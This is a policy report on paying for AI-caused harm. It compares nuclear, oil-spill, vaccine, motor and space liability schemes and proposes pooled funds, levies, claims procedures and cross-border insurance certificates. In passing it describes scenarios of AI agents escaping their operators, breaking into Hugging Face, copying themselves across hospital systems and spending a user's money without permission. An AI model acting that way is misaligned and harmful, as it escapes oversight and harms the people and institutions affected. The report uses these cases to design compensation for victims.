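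An AI treaty could use the same formula with computing capacity in place of reactors. The countries that gain most from the industry would then pay most, but the United States would owe so much that it would have a strong reason not to join. The public money in the Brussels scheme goes only to victims in member states. If an AI treaty copied that rule and Kenya had not joined, the Kenyan patients would get nothing from the second and third tiers.

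### What Fukushima cost

The Japanese government puts the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at ¥23.4 trillion, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors. The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) reports that the plant's owner, TEPCO, should bear about ¥17 trillion of this, and that the total could rise because full-scale removal of the melted fuel has not begun.

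Compensation is the fairer comparison with the American and European funds, because dismantling a reactor is the owner's expense. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion to victims and for decontamination, according to a report by Japan's Board of Audit described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). At 150 yen to the dollar, that is $78 billion, nearly five times the American total and roughly 40 times the European minimum.

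TEPCO could not have raised that much. The state advanced ¥11.5 trillion through a public body and is recovering it partly from Japan's nuclear operators, which together pay ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of that, and companies that had no part in the accident pay the other ¥127.1 billion. TEPCO also makes an extra payment that varies with its finances, but it paid none for 2022, when it made a loss. The state also hopes to profit from selling TEPCO shares. If everything goes to plan, it will have its money back in the 2050 financial year. If the share price and TEPCO's extra payments stay at recent levels, that will take until 2065.

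Even then, taxpayers will have paid the interest, which the Board of Audit calculates would be about ¥102 billion a year at March 2026 rates. The recovery dates do not account for this interest.

The Japanese state did all this without being legally responsible for the accident. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that high courts ordered TEPCO to pay evacuees but ruled that the government was not liable, and that the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine such cases in January 2026. A government facing an AI catastrophe would probably also end up paying, regardless of its existing law, because otherwise thousands of people would be left without help.

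### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier AI firms. If one firm caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. In the $50 billion example, they would owe the $38 billion left after the developer's insurance and assets, unless the law capped their contribution, for example at $15 billion.

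The idea comes from American insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer becomes insolvent, the other insurers in the state pay its policyholders' claims, up to a limit. The associations usually cap what each insurer pays in a year, often at about 2 per cent of its premiums, so a single failure rarely threatens the rest. An AI catastrophe could cost far more, relative to the size of the surviving firms, than an insurer's insolvency does.

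Friedman thinks the cleanest trigger for the rivals' duty to pay is exhaustion, meaning that they pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has. He worries, though, that bankruptcy could break up a team close to a major safety advance or deliver its technology to a less scrupulous buyer. The trigger could instead be a fixed sum, a percentage of the firm's capacity to pay, or an agency's decision. If the rivals paid early, their payment could be treated as a loan to the firm. Exhaustion still seems the best rule, because a bankruptcy court can wipe out the shareholders while an administrator keeps the safety staff and guards the model weights, whereas an agency with discretion would face intense lobbying from a firm that wanted rescuing.

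Each rival's share would reflect its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. He compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, charges banks according to their finances and risks. Suppose the formula weighted computing power and revenue equally and ignored parameters. A firm with 50 per cent of the rivals' combined computing power and 30 per cent of their combined revenue would owe 40 per cent of a $15 billion pool, or $6 billion.

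That formula measures a firm's size much better than how careful it is. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one tested every model for months and the other barely tested at all. A developer that used extra computing power on safety tests would owe slightly more. Friedman himself warns that safety rules based on a fixed number of parameters can go out of date as smaller models become more dangerous. Independent inspections would be a better basis for the shares, with the formula as a starting point.

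Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* argues that developers would watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common precautions if they might have to pay for each other's disasters. They might also insure one another through a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms do, with more cover for members that met higher safety standards. This would suit a fast-moving industry, since the firms understand the technology better than regulators do.

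Free-riding is a serious obstacle. Suppose a $100 million programme of mutual inspections would reduce the pool's expected payments by $200 million. If four firms shared the saving equally, each would gain $50 million, so none would pay for the programme alone. They would have to fund it together, and each would prefer the others to contribute more. Developers outside the scheme could benefit from the safety work without paying, and a member could leave the scheme by moving its training runs abroad.

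The nuclear industry has partly overcome this problem. American nuclear companies that belong to a particular insurance mutual must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practice. Trout describes how the institute once got a company's two top executives removed by showing the company's board and the regulator the warnings it had ignored. But shared financial risk was only one of the pressures on these companies, which also feared that another accident would turn the public and the government against all of them. Many also had local monopolies, so they lost little by opening their plants to each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff.

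The insurance precedent is less encouraging. In 1997 Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith reported that American insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier investments after states created guaranty funds, while mutual insurers did not. Any monitoring by rival insurers was not enough to prevent this. The responsible firm would still lose all its assets before the pool paid, which, as Friedman would point out, gives it a reason to be careful. But it faces the same loss under ordinary liability, and the pool adds no further penalty.

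Cooperation between rivals can also turn into collusion. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrict competition. An exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would do little harm. Exempting agreements on release dates would be riskier, because developers could delay a product for safety reasons or to avoid competing, and an outsider might struggle to tell which. A regulator should have to approve agreements on release dates, and the exemption should not cover prices.

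Finally, a pool would make careful firms pay for a reckless one. A developer that had publicly warned about a rival's tests might still owe $6 billion when they went wrong, and might cut its own safety budget to pay it. The Price-Anderson Act limits this problem by capping payments per reactor and per year. An AI pool should do the same. It should also give members the right to have independent inspectors examine every other member, because it would be hard to justify charging a company for a danger it had no right to investigate.

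Friedman accepts that the pool, like insurance, works only if victims can win against the responsible developer.

### Should the law cap what a developer owes?

A liability cap makes a company's maximum liability predictable. Insurers can't sell unlimited coverage, and investors may avoid an industry in which one accident could cost a company everything it owns. The NRC credits the American cap on nuclear liability with encouraging private investment in nuclear power. Trout's proposal for AI combines a high cap with compulsory insurance up to the same amount.

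Nobody currently sells that much cover, and without it a liability cap mainly saves the developer money. Suppose the developer in the first example has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the $50 billion loss. It can pay $12 billion, including its insurance, so its expected payment is $120 million a year. A $5 billion cap would cut that to $50 million. The $70 million difference is an annual subsidy that appears in no government budget, and victims pay for it if the accident happens. The cap also weakens the developer's reason to take precautions.

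However, the developer's limited funds are a bigger part of the problem than the cap. The expected harm is $500 million a year, and even without a cap, the developer couldn't pay for $380 million of it.

Japan's experience supports both sides of the debate over liability caps. Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, yet the state still had to advance nearly all the compensation for the Fukushima accident. But TEPCO, the plant's operator, is still paying 15 years later. If the law had capped its liability at the ¥120 billion of cover then compulsory for a large plant, TEPCO would have owed about 1 per cent of the compensation it has paid.

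For AI, it is better to cap other developers' contributions but not the liability of the developer that caused the harm. The others need a limit because they can't directly control the risk. If governments later find that insurers will cover a far larger sum if liability is capped, Trout's bargain would be worth reconsidering.

### The state as insurer of last resort

The state accepts responsibility as insurer of last resort for losses above a nuclear operator's limit, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*. Usually only a state can borrow tens of billions of dollars within days of a disaster and spread the cost over decades. A state guarantee can also keep insurance available to an industry. After many insurers stopped covering terrorism in 2001, Congress passed a law in 2002 under which the federal government shares their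 losses from a large attack. This limited insurers' own losses, so they could sell the cover again.

A guarantee also makes the activity look cheaper than it is. In the example, the states have a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $13 billion, so their promise costs $130 million a year on average. If they charge nothing for it, taxpayers subsidise the developer by that amount. Tran objects to public backing mainly because of this subsidy. The developer and its insurers also have less reason to worry about the largest losses.

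An explicit state guarantee with a fixed limit is better than refusing to promise anything. Without a promise, investors who saw Japan rescue TEPCO might still expect the same for AI developers, who would then get the subsidy without paying a fee or meeting any safety conditions. Under an explicit guarantee, states could charge an annual fee, withdraw it from developers that fail inspections, and recover any payouts from the industry afterwards.

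### Charging for the guarantee

The simplest charge is a levy on revenue, which is easy to collect because companies already report their sales. If frontier developers together earned $150 billion a year, a levy of 1 per cent would raise $1.5 billion a year, enough to fill a $15 billion pool in ten years before interest. But it would not charge developers for dangerous models that earn no revenue, such as the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and open-weight models that anyone can download for free.

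A levy on computing power would reach both, as long as developers paid it when they trained their models. It would be harder to collect, because a regulator would need reliable records from data centres and developers could report a large training run as several small ones. Like Friedman's formula, it would charge for size instead of danger. A regime could combine a computing levy on training with a revenue levy on sales, and give a discount to developers that pass independent inspections.

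Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors. An insurer or a compensation fund sells a bond and keeps the proceeds in a separate account. If no catastrophe happens before the bond expires, investors get their money back with generous interest. If one does happen, some or all of the money goes to victims and the investors lose that amount. Suppose a fund sold $1 billion of bonds with a 1 per cent annual risk of total loss, and investors wanted 6 percentage points more interest than on a safe bond. The cover would cost $60 million a year against an expected annual payout of $10 million. That is expensive, but the cash would already be in the account, and the public could use the price as an outside estimate of the danger.

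These bonds work best when everyone can agree on what happened. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed at a named weather station, but no instrument measures an AI catastrophe. Complicated conditions can delay payment. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid about $196 million in April 2020, after the coronavirus had spread around the world. Insurers have sold bonds for large cyberattacks since 2023, so a bond for attacks by AI agents is plausible, though the market would need to grow enormously to provide $15 billion.

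Collecting money in advance, by levy or bond, has an advantage over billing every company after an accident, as the American nuclear scheme does, because the accident may also cut the companies' income. Every reactor in Japan had shut down by May 2012, a little over a year after the Fukushima accident, yet their operators still had to contribute to the compensation TEPCO owed. An AI catastrophe could likewise lead governments to suspend other developers' models, cutting those firms' income when they owed the pool billions.

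## How would victims claim and receive compensation?

Most victims would do best with a fund that pays them first and then recovers the money from the responsible company. Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for people like the Kenyan patients, and a fund that never pursued anyone would let careless developers off too lightly. But several existing funds have paid very few people, because victims did not know about them, missed a deadline or lacked documents.

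### From incident to payment

The table shows how a claim could proceed if an international authority ran the fund.

| Step | What the developer or deployer must do | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the authority and every known victim within days | Announce the incident in local languages |
| Records | Keep the model version, instructions, outputs and agents' actions | Secure a copy and protect private data |
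| Proof | Hand over test results and answer technical questions | Decide whether AI caused the incident, then check each claimant's link to it |
| Valuation | Supply any figures it holds on the loss | Apply a published scale |
| Interim payment | Contribute, if it accepts responsibility | Advance money for treatment and lost wages |
| Final award | Reimburse the fund | Pay the balance and give written reasons |
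| Appeal | Dispute its own bill without delaying the victim's payment | Send the file to an independent tribunal |

Victims need to be told about an intrusion because they can't claim for one they don't know about. OpenAI didn't discover June's Medicare breach until August. If the deadline for telling victims ran from the day of discovery, companies would have a reason not to look, so developers should also have to search their agents' records regularly.

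Those records are often the only evidence of what a system did. If the Malaysian firm deletes conversations after 30 days and a patient's kidneys fail after 60, nobody can check what the chatbot told the nurse. The firm should keep encrypted copies for several years. So should any business that runs an open-weight model, because the developer never sees the conversations. *Catastrophic Liability* cites an aviation software standard that requires documentation throughout a program's life. When a company can't produce the required records, the authority should presume that they would have supported the claimant, much as European courts will be able to presume a defect.

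### Proving that AI caused the loss

The authority could settle part of every patient's claim at once by putting the nurse's question to the same version of the chatbot a thousand times and counting the wrong doses. Each patient would then have to show only that the clinic used that version and that they took the dose.

The medical link is harder to prove, because kidney damage has many causes. Suppose 1,000 patients took the wrong dose and 30 suffered kidney damage, when doctors would normally expect 10. The chatbot probably caused 20 of the 30 cases, but nobody can tell which. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused each patient's damage would award all 30 full compensation. If only 18 had suffered damage, the chance that the chatbot caused any given case would be 44 per cent, and the court would award them nothing.

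A fund could instead pay each patient in proportion to that chance, 67 per cent of the loss in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. The developer's total bill would then match the harm it probably caused. But the real victims would receive less than they lost, so the fund should use this method only when no better evidence can distinguish them from the other patients.

Some vaccine schemes simplify the question of causation with an injury table, a list of injuries that officials presume a vaccine caused if they appear within a set time. These tables are slow to write. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the federal scheme for vaccines and drugs used in emergencies. Officials began work on the scheme's Covid-19 table in February 2022 and planned to publish a proposed version in November 2024. An AI authority should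 draft tables for the most likely injuries before it needs them.

### Valuation and appeals

A fixed scale makes claims easier to value, but a crude one is unfair. Britain pays £120,000 to anyone left at least 60 per cent disabled by a vaccine, and nothing to anyone below that level. In 2022 it rejected 21 people on this ground after accepting that a vaccine had injured them, according to the University of Oxford's *NFCS KPI Summary* (2024), which compares Covid-19 vaccine compensation schemes and was funded by a pharmaceutical trade body.

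The fixed sum didn't make Britain's decisions fast, either. Claims from 2022 took 41 weeks on average, the longest in the comparison, while the quickest schemes took four to five months even though they had to value each injury. Proof and staffing seem to cause more delay than valuation does. A Kenyan patient who needs dialysis can't wait 41 weeks, so the fund should advance the cost of treatment once it has confirmed the incident and a doctor has confirmed the injury. It should ask for the money back only in cases of fraud.

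A low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean that claimants are satisfied. Norwegians challenged 21 per cent of decisions in 2022 and Britons only 9 per cent, although Britain accepted far fewer claims. The University of Oxford suggests that British claimants may have found it harder to judge whether officials had followed the right procedure. Written reasons would help claimants judge this. The appeal body should also be independent of the fund, whereas the COVAX scheme appoints the experts who hear its appeals.

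### Courts, no-fault funds and funds that recover their money

A court can award full damages and expose a company's conduct in public, but a user who made a mistake may get no compensation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), an analysis for the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission after he had logged it into his grocery account. In 33 American states, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing, so a developer would have good reason to blame the user.

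Under a no-fault scheme, which Haykel calls a "net", victims need only show that they suffered a harm on the scheme's list. They are paid sooner, and developers can predict their costs better. Haykel also identifies three weaknesses. There is too little accident data to set contributions accurately. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidising the others. And developers could take less care because the pool pays for the harm they cause.

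Compulsory membership would solve the second problem. For the first, Haykel suggests incident reporting and small pilot schemes, such as one for unauthorised payments by financial agents. These ideas suit everyday losses like the eggs, but Haykel sets catastrophes aside, so the analysis offers little guidance on a $50 billion attack.

A no-fault scheme can also work much like a court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), Americans injured by routine vaccines file a petition in the Court of Federal Claims, and manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits. The programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. If the court's official doesn't decide within 240 days, not counting suspensions, the claimant may withdraw and sue. An AI fund should give claimants the same option, because it would put pressure on a slow authority.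 It shouldn't give AI companies the same protection from lawsuits, which is better suited to vaccines than to chatbots.

The third route keeps most of the speed and still holds the developer liable. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money. Victims normally have to ask the polluter first and can turn to the fund if the polluter hasn't settled within 90 days. A similar fund for AI would pay the Kenyan patients their $1 million and then sue the developer in California. If it recovered $700,000, its contributors would bear the other $300,000 and the patients would lose nothing. The fund would also have lawyers and engineers, so the developer would have much more to fear from it than from a few patients.

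### COVAX and the missing claimants

COVAX, which supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, created the first international vaccine compensation scheme. According to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*, people in 92 economies, including refugees, could apply free of charge if a COVAX vaccine caused permanent impairment or death. They needed evidence from registered healthcare providers, and a contractor's panel of nurses reviewed the claims. The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* reports that claimants had to choose between the scheme and a lawsuit.

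The COVAX scheme's design is close to what the Kenyan patients need, but hardly anyone used it. By 31 May 2024, after 1.75 billion doses, it had received 172 applications or enquiries, of which only 23 clearly concerned a COVAX vaccine. The University of Oxford's figure for the acceptance rate implies that one or two claims succeeded. Britain, which also compensates only serious injuries, received 21 claims per million doses. At that rate, COVAX would have received more than 36,000. Two similar schemes, run by an African Union body and UNICEF, are understood to have received none.

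European Pharmaceutical Review's *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme* shows that a lack of money did not keep COVAX from compensating people. Because COVAX doesn't publish its awards, outsiders can't judge whether they were adequate. The most likely explanation for the missing claims is that people didn't know they could apply. COVAX left publicity to national governments, and most of those countries had no tradition of such schemes. Before the pandemic, the schemes existed mainly in high-income countries (University of Oxford, 2026). Sonia Macleod, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford that simply creating a scheme "is not enough".

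Estonia's scheme was also new, but it received more claims per dose than any other in the comparison. Estonians could apply online, and the state already held a digital record of their vaccinations and treatment. An AI fund could go further by looking for victims instead of waiting for claims. The Malaysian firm knows which clinics subscribe to its chatbot, so the authority should ask those clinics to find the patients.

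Victims would need more than publicity to get compensation. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* shows that the American emergency scheme had received 14,760 claims by 1 June 2026. Officials had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90. They rejected 3,081 for missing medical records and 2,673 for missing the deadline, which is normally one year after treatment. These two reasons account for almost three-quarters of the rejections, which means many people lost without anyone deciding whether a vaccine had hurt them.

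The scheme had four staff when the pandemic began, and claimants had to apply by post. Sweden coped better with its surge in claims, according to GAO, because it already had contracts for extra medical reviewers. Swedish claimants can also authorise the scheme to collect their medical records for them. Both measures would cost an AI fund little, and collecting records would help poor claimants most.

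### Oil spills

The international oil pollution funds have compensated victims of tanker accidents since 1978. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. The main fund then raises the total to roughly $280 million per spill (about 203 million special drawing rights). In some countries, a supplementary fund raises it further, to about $1 billion. Fishermen, hotels and governments can claim for clean-up, damaged property and some lost income, and most settle without going to court.

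The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999. The fund received about 7,000 claims and eventually paid roughly €130 million on nearly 6,000 of them. At first it paid only half of each approved claim, because the money might run out. It raised the share to 80 per cent in 2001 and to 100 per cent in 2003.

Victims of the *Prestige*, which sank off Spain in 2002, did much worse. About €171.5 million was available, and the fund began by paying 15 per cent of each approved loss. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court approved claims of about €1.6 billion, more than nine times the money available. Even a fund with fair procedures can leave victims with most of their losses uncompensated if governments set its limit too low.

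Poor claimants often struggle to prove a loss of income. After an oil spill off South Korea in 2007, thousands of people who gathered shellfish by hand had no sales records. Officials can estimate such losses from typical catches and local prices, but this makes it easier for claimants to exaggerate. An AI fund would have the same difficulty with a market trader whose mobile payments stopped for a week. Paying everyone in the affected area a small standard amount would probably cost less than investigating each trader's claim.

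### The Gulf Coast Claims Facility

After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the company agreed to set aside $20 billion. A claims facility run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg opened that August and decided claims faster than any ordinary court could have. According to a review for the US Justice Department, it processed more than a million claims in about 18 months and paid about $6.2 billion to over 220,000 people and businesses, an average of about $28,000 each.

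The fund paid quickly partly because it let claimants take a "quick payment", $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business, with almost no further paperwork if they gave up the right to sue. Many accepted. This suited people whose losses were small and had ended, but someone behind on the rent might have signed away a much larger claim. An AI fund should offer small payments without requiring claimants to give up the right to sue, and deduct them from any later award.

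The facility also underpaid some claimants and paid some false claims. The review led to about $64 million in extra payments to some 7,300 claimants, and prosecutors convicted people who had invented jobs or businesses on the coast. A sensible balance would be to check a sample of small claims and every large one, since paying a few false $1,000 claims does less harm than making everyone wait a year.

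### When the money runs short

If $40 billion is available to meet the earlier $50 billion loss, equal treatment means every claimant receives 80 per cent of their claim. The oil funds follow this rule, which is simple and prevents a rich bank from collecting in full just because its lawyers filed first.

The authority won't know the total value of claims at the start. If it thinks that claims could reach $80 billion, it can safely pay only 50 per cent of each claim at first, and then another 30 per cent if the total turns out to be $50 billion. It should pay for urgent treatment without waiting for this calculation.

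Injury claims should be paid before property claims. Paying the $8 billion of death and injury claims in full would cost other claimants only about four cents in the dollar. Injured people can't postpone treatment, while a company waiting for compensation can borrow against its future earnings. There is also a strong case for paying some property claims last. After the *Erika* spill, the French state and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, agreed to wait until other victims had been paid.

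Suppose governments and insurers hold $12 billion of the $50 billion in claims, and households and ordinary businesses hold $30 billion for property and financial losses. If the fund paid the injured first, then households and businesses, all of them would recover their full losses. Governments and insurers would share the remaining $2 billion, or 17 per cent of what they lost. Insurers would raise their premiums, but they could spread that cost over millions of customers.

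### Should awards follow local incomes?

COVAX calculated awards by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) per head by 12, and then by a factor from 0.1 to 1.5 for the severity of the injury. In a country where GDP per head is $2,000, the largest award would be $36,000. COVAX also paid an additional $100 for each day in hospital, for up to 60 days, in every country.

The formula was less controversial for COVAX than it would be for AI, because COVAX served only poorer countries. Under a worldwide fund, a victim in a country with a GDP of $80,000 per head would receive $1.44 million, 40 times as much as someone with the same injury in a country with $2,000 per head. Some of that difference is reasonable, because replacing a nurse's lost salary costs less in Nairobi than in New York. But the injury is just as painful in both cities, and imported medicines may cost as much.

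A fairer fund would pay actual treatment costs and lost earnings, plus a sum for the injury itself, the same in every country. It should also set a minimum payment for lost earnings, so that people who work without formal pay are covered. This would cost more than COVAX's formula in poor countries, but it would also improve developers' incentives. If an injury in Kenya costs a developer one-fortieth as much as one in a rich country, the developer has less reason to test its model in Swahili.

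### Claims after a loss of control

If an AI system escapes its operators, victims may have nobody to sue. Motor insurance offers a close precedent. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance through a levy, pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and EU countries must have similar bodies. The victim has to show that a vehicle caused the injury, but doesn't have to find the driver.

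The oil funds do much the same. In February 2021 tar washed up along Israel's coast, and the main fund accepted that the tar came from an unknown tanker. Under a similar AI rule, victims would have to show that an AI agent caused the loss, but not which company's agent it was. This rule would have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI had never come forward. If investigators later traced the agent, the fund could bill its developer.

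Fraud is a greater danger when there is no defendant to contradict the claimant. A driver can scrape his own car and blame a stranger, so EU law lets countries restrict claims for property damage by untraced vehicles. Likewise, a company that lost its data through its own mistake might blame a rogue agent. The authority should therefore pay such claims only after its own investigators have confirmed an AI incident, and should make businesses, but not injured people, bear the first part of each loss.

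Victims of an ordinary human hacker would still get nothing from this fund. Many attacks will involve both a person and an AI tool, so the authority will sometimes find it hard to decide which ones qualify. The fund should pay if an AI agent chose or carried out a substantial part of the attack, because a victim can't be expected to know how closely someone was directing the agent.

The harm may also be continuing when claims open. If an agent is still copying itself between hospitals' computers, for example, a final award would be guesswork. The fund should therefore pay monthly for losses to date, and no company should be able to buy a final settlement until the agent has stopped. BP began paying claims while oil was still flowing into the Gulf, so early payment is practical.

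Stopping an agent can cause large losses. Suppose a cloud provider shuts down a data centre for two days, which costs its customers $300 million but prevents $2 billion of further damage. If the provider expects to compensate those customers itself, it may hesitate. The fund should promptly pay the costs of reasonable containment. It should judge what was reasonable by what the provider knew at the time, as the oil funds do when a clean-up method seemed sensible but failed. The developer whose agent escaped should pay for its own containment work.

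Restoration should return a victim to its earlier position. For a hospital, that means rebuilding machines, restoring records and checking that no copy of the agent remains. Checking could take months, and the hospital should be able to claim the cost without first proving that a copy was there.

### Harm that appears years later

Existing schemes set different deadlines for claims. The American emergency scheme generally allows one year, while Sweden allows ten years. COVAX allows up to five years from vaccination but will accept no claims after 30 June 2027, so someone vaccinated in June 2023 has about four years. Oil spill victims must go to court within three years of the damage and within six years of the incident.

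A six-year limit could exclude some victims of AI, because an AI agent might leave a flaw in a water company's software that poisons people eight years later. The fund could give claimants three years from the day they discover the harm and its link to AI, with a final limit of 25 years for injuries and ten for property damage. These limits follow the EU's product liability law but are more generous to injured people.

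The fund would need a reserve for late claims. If it held back $4 billion of its $40 billion, claimants with $50 billion of approved losses would at first receive 72 per cent of that amount. The fund could release part of the reserve every few years as the chance of new injuries fell, bringing earlier claimants up to 80 per cent if no late claims arrived.

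## How could liability be made binding in every country?

The most practical way to bind AI companies across borders is probably for a group of countries with large markets to require proof of insurance from every developer that sells or trains models there. Oil tankers are already subject to a similar rule. A treaty that every country joined would protect victims better, but the United States opposes global rules on AI, and several liability treaties with less powerful opponents never took effect.

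### Why one country's rule may fail

Suppose a country's strict liability law would cost a developer $100 million a year in premiums and damages, and moving its training runs abroad would cost $30 million a year. If the law covers only training inside the country, the developer saves $70 million a year by leaving. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls this regulatory arbitrage.

A better-drafted law would cover any company with its headquarters or customers in the country, wherever it trains its models. To escape the law, a developer would have to move its headquarters and give up its sales in that country. Large developers also have a lot to move. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) puts Anthropic's future commitments to buy or lease computing power and infrastructure at about $900 billion. A smaller developer that rents its computers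 by the month can leave much more easily.

A government also has little reason to burden its own companies for the sake of foreigners. If a precaution cost American developers $40 million a year and prevented $10 million of harm in the United States and $90 million elsewhere, the world would gain $60 million. But a Congress that counted only American losses would reject it.

Finally, governments fear falling behind their rivals in AI. If the United States and China both adopted strict liability, neither would lose ground to the other as a result, but each might prefer that only its rival adopted it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers want international agreements partly because competition could lead states to neglect safety. The fear of falling behind is probably exaggerated for everyday harm, since careful developers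 would pay little and much of the compensation would go to the country's own citizens. It is more serious for projects that governments consider vital to their security.

Even a country with a good liability law may struggle to establish what happened. Hindustan Times' *Why AI needs universal accountability*, an opinion article, notes that Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Anthropic's Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, and that Beijing rejected the accusation. Without agreed standards of evidence, a court in one country could award damages based on findings that another country refused to accept.

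### When national law reaches foreign companies

A country has the most power over companies that want something from it. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put their systems on the European market, even if they have no office there, and regulators can order a system withdrawn. A developer that earns billions of dollars in Europe will usually comply.

Kenya has much less leverage. If a developer made a profit of $2 million a year there and an insurance certificate cost $5 million, it would stop selling to Kenyans. But if 30 countries accepted the same certificate and the developer's combined profit in them was $200 million, it would buy one. Small countries therefore gain much by acting together.

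Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, instead makes the business that deploys a high-risk system compensate victims even if it followed every rule, subject to some exemptions. Legal 500's *Who Pays When An AI System Causes Harm Despite Compliance?* (2026) explains that the deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer if their contract provides for it. Victims can therefore claim against a business in their own country instead of suing a developer abroad. But a small deployer, such as a clinic, may not have the money to compensate them or the bargaining power to get a reimbursement clause from a large foreign developer.

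A country can't enforce liability by threatening to deny market access to a company that sells nothing there. For example, a Kenyan hospital could lose its records to a model that escaped from a test abroad, and the model's developer might have no customers in Kenya. Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty because people in Kenya can download them even if the developer sells nothing there. A rule tied to computing power would reach both kinds of developer, provided the countries that host the computers agreed to enforce it.

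### Should states pay for their companies?

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes governments liable, even for launches by private companies. A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. It must pay for any damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was careless. For collisions in space, liability depends on fault. Two states that launch together are jointly and severally liable. About 100 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

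Only one case has tested the convention seriously. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of what Canada had spent, without admitting liability.

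The convention defines damage as death, injury and harm to property, and doesn't mention clean-up. Canada had to argue that radioactive debris on its land counted as property damage. An AI treaty that didn't mention the cost of investigating a break-in would invite the same kind of dispute.

The space rule, if applied to AI, would let Kenya claim the patients' losses from the United States. If the American developer had trained its model in Norway, Kenya could claim the full amount from either government. Both governments would have a strong reason to supervise developers and to recover the money from them. American law already requires launch companies to insure against third-party claims, up to the largest loss that officials consider probable or $500 million, whichever is less.

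However, the patients would lose control of their claim, because only states can use the convention. A government may drop a case to protect a trade deal. If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound. No such commission is known to have met.

General international law offers even less. A state normally isn't responsible for what a private company does, although it must take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* includes this "no-harm" principle among the existing rules that people underestimate. In 1941 a tribunal applied it to fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farms in Washington state, and Canada paid. But Canada had agreed to arbitration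 beforehand, and the United States hasn't agreed to anything similar for AI.

State liability makes sense for government systems and as a last resort when a state has failed to enforce compulsory insurance. As the main rule, it would make taxpayers pay first for commercial accidents. The superpowers accepted state liability for space launches in 1972, when nearly all launches were their own, but they would find it much harder to accept for thousands of private AI products.

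### Insurance certificates for oil tankers

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions, and caps that liability. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must hold insurance or similar security. A government checks the cover and issues a certificate. Each member state must ensure that every such ship entering or leaving its ports is covered, wherever it is registered.

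The port rule largely solves the problem of countries that don't join. A shipowner gains little by registering in a country outside the convention, because the ship still needs cover to deliver oil to any of the more than 140 member states. Owners from non-member countries can get a certificate from a member state. Victims sue where the pollution happened, can claim directly from the insurer, and can have the judgment enforced in other member states. The related compensation funds have paid thousands of claims.

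A country that rejects a treaty may still accept the idea behind it. The United States never joined this one, but it uses much the same method. A law passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 requires operators of most ships over 300 gross tons to prove that they can pay for pollution before the ships enter American waters.

A certificate is reliable only if someone checks the insurance behind it. Since 2022, some tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have sailed with false or worthless insurance papers. An AI regulator could confirm cover electronically with the insurer every day and cancel the certificate as soon as the policy lapsed.

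The harder problem is that software doesn't have to pass through a port. The nearest equivalents are cloud services, app stores, payment companies and data centres, which could all refuse to deal with an uncertified developer. Their refusal would stop most commercial sales, but it wouldn't stop someone from copying a model's weights from a file-sharing site.

### Air travel, nuclear power and modified organisms

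The Montreal Convention of 1999 is among the most successful liability treaties. An airline must pay for a passenger's death or bodily injury in an accident on an international flight, up to roughly $200,000, even if it wasn't negligent. It must also pay for any loss above that sum unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Around 140 parties have joined, including the United States, China and the EU, and airlines' insurers pay claims routinely.

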